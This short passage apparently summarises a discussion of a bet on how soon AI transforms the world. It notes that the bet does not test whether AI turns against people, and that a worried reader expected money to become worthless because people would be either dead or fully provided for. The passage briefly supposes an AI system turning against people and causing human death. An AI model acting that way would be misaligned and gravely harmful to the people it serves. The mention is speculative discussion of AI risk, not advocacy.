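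The bet would test how soon AI transforms the world, but not whether it turns against people. The worried reader expected money to lose its value either way, because people would be dead or have everything they wanted.
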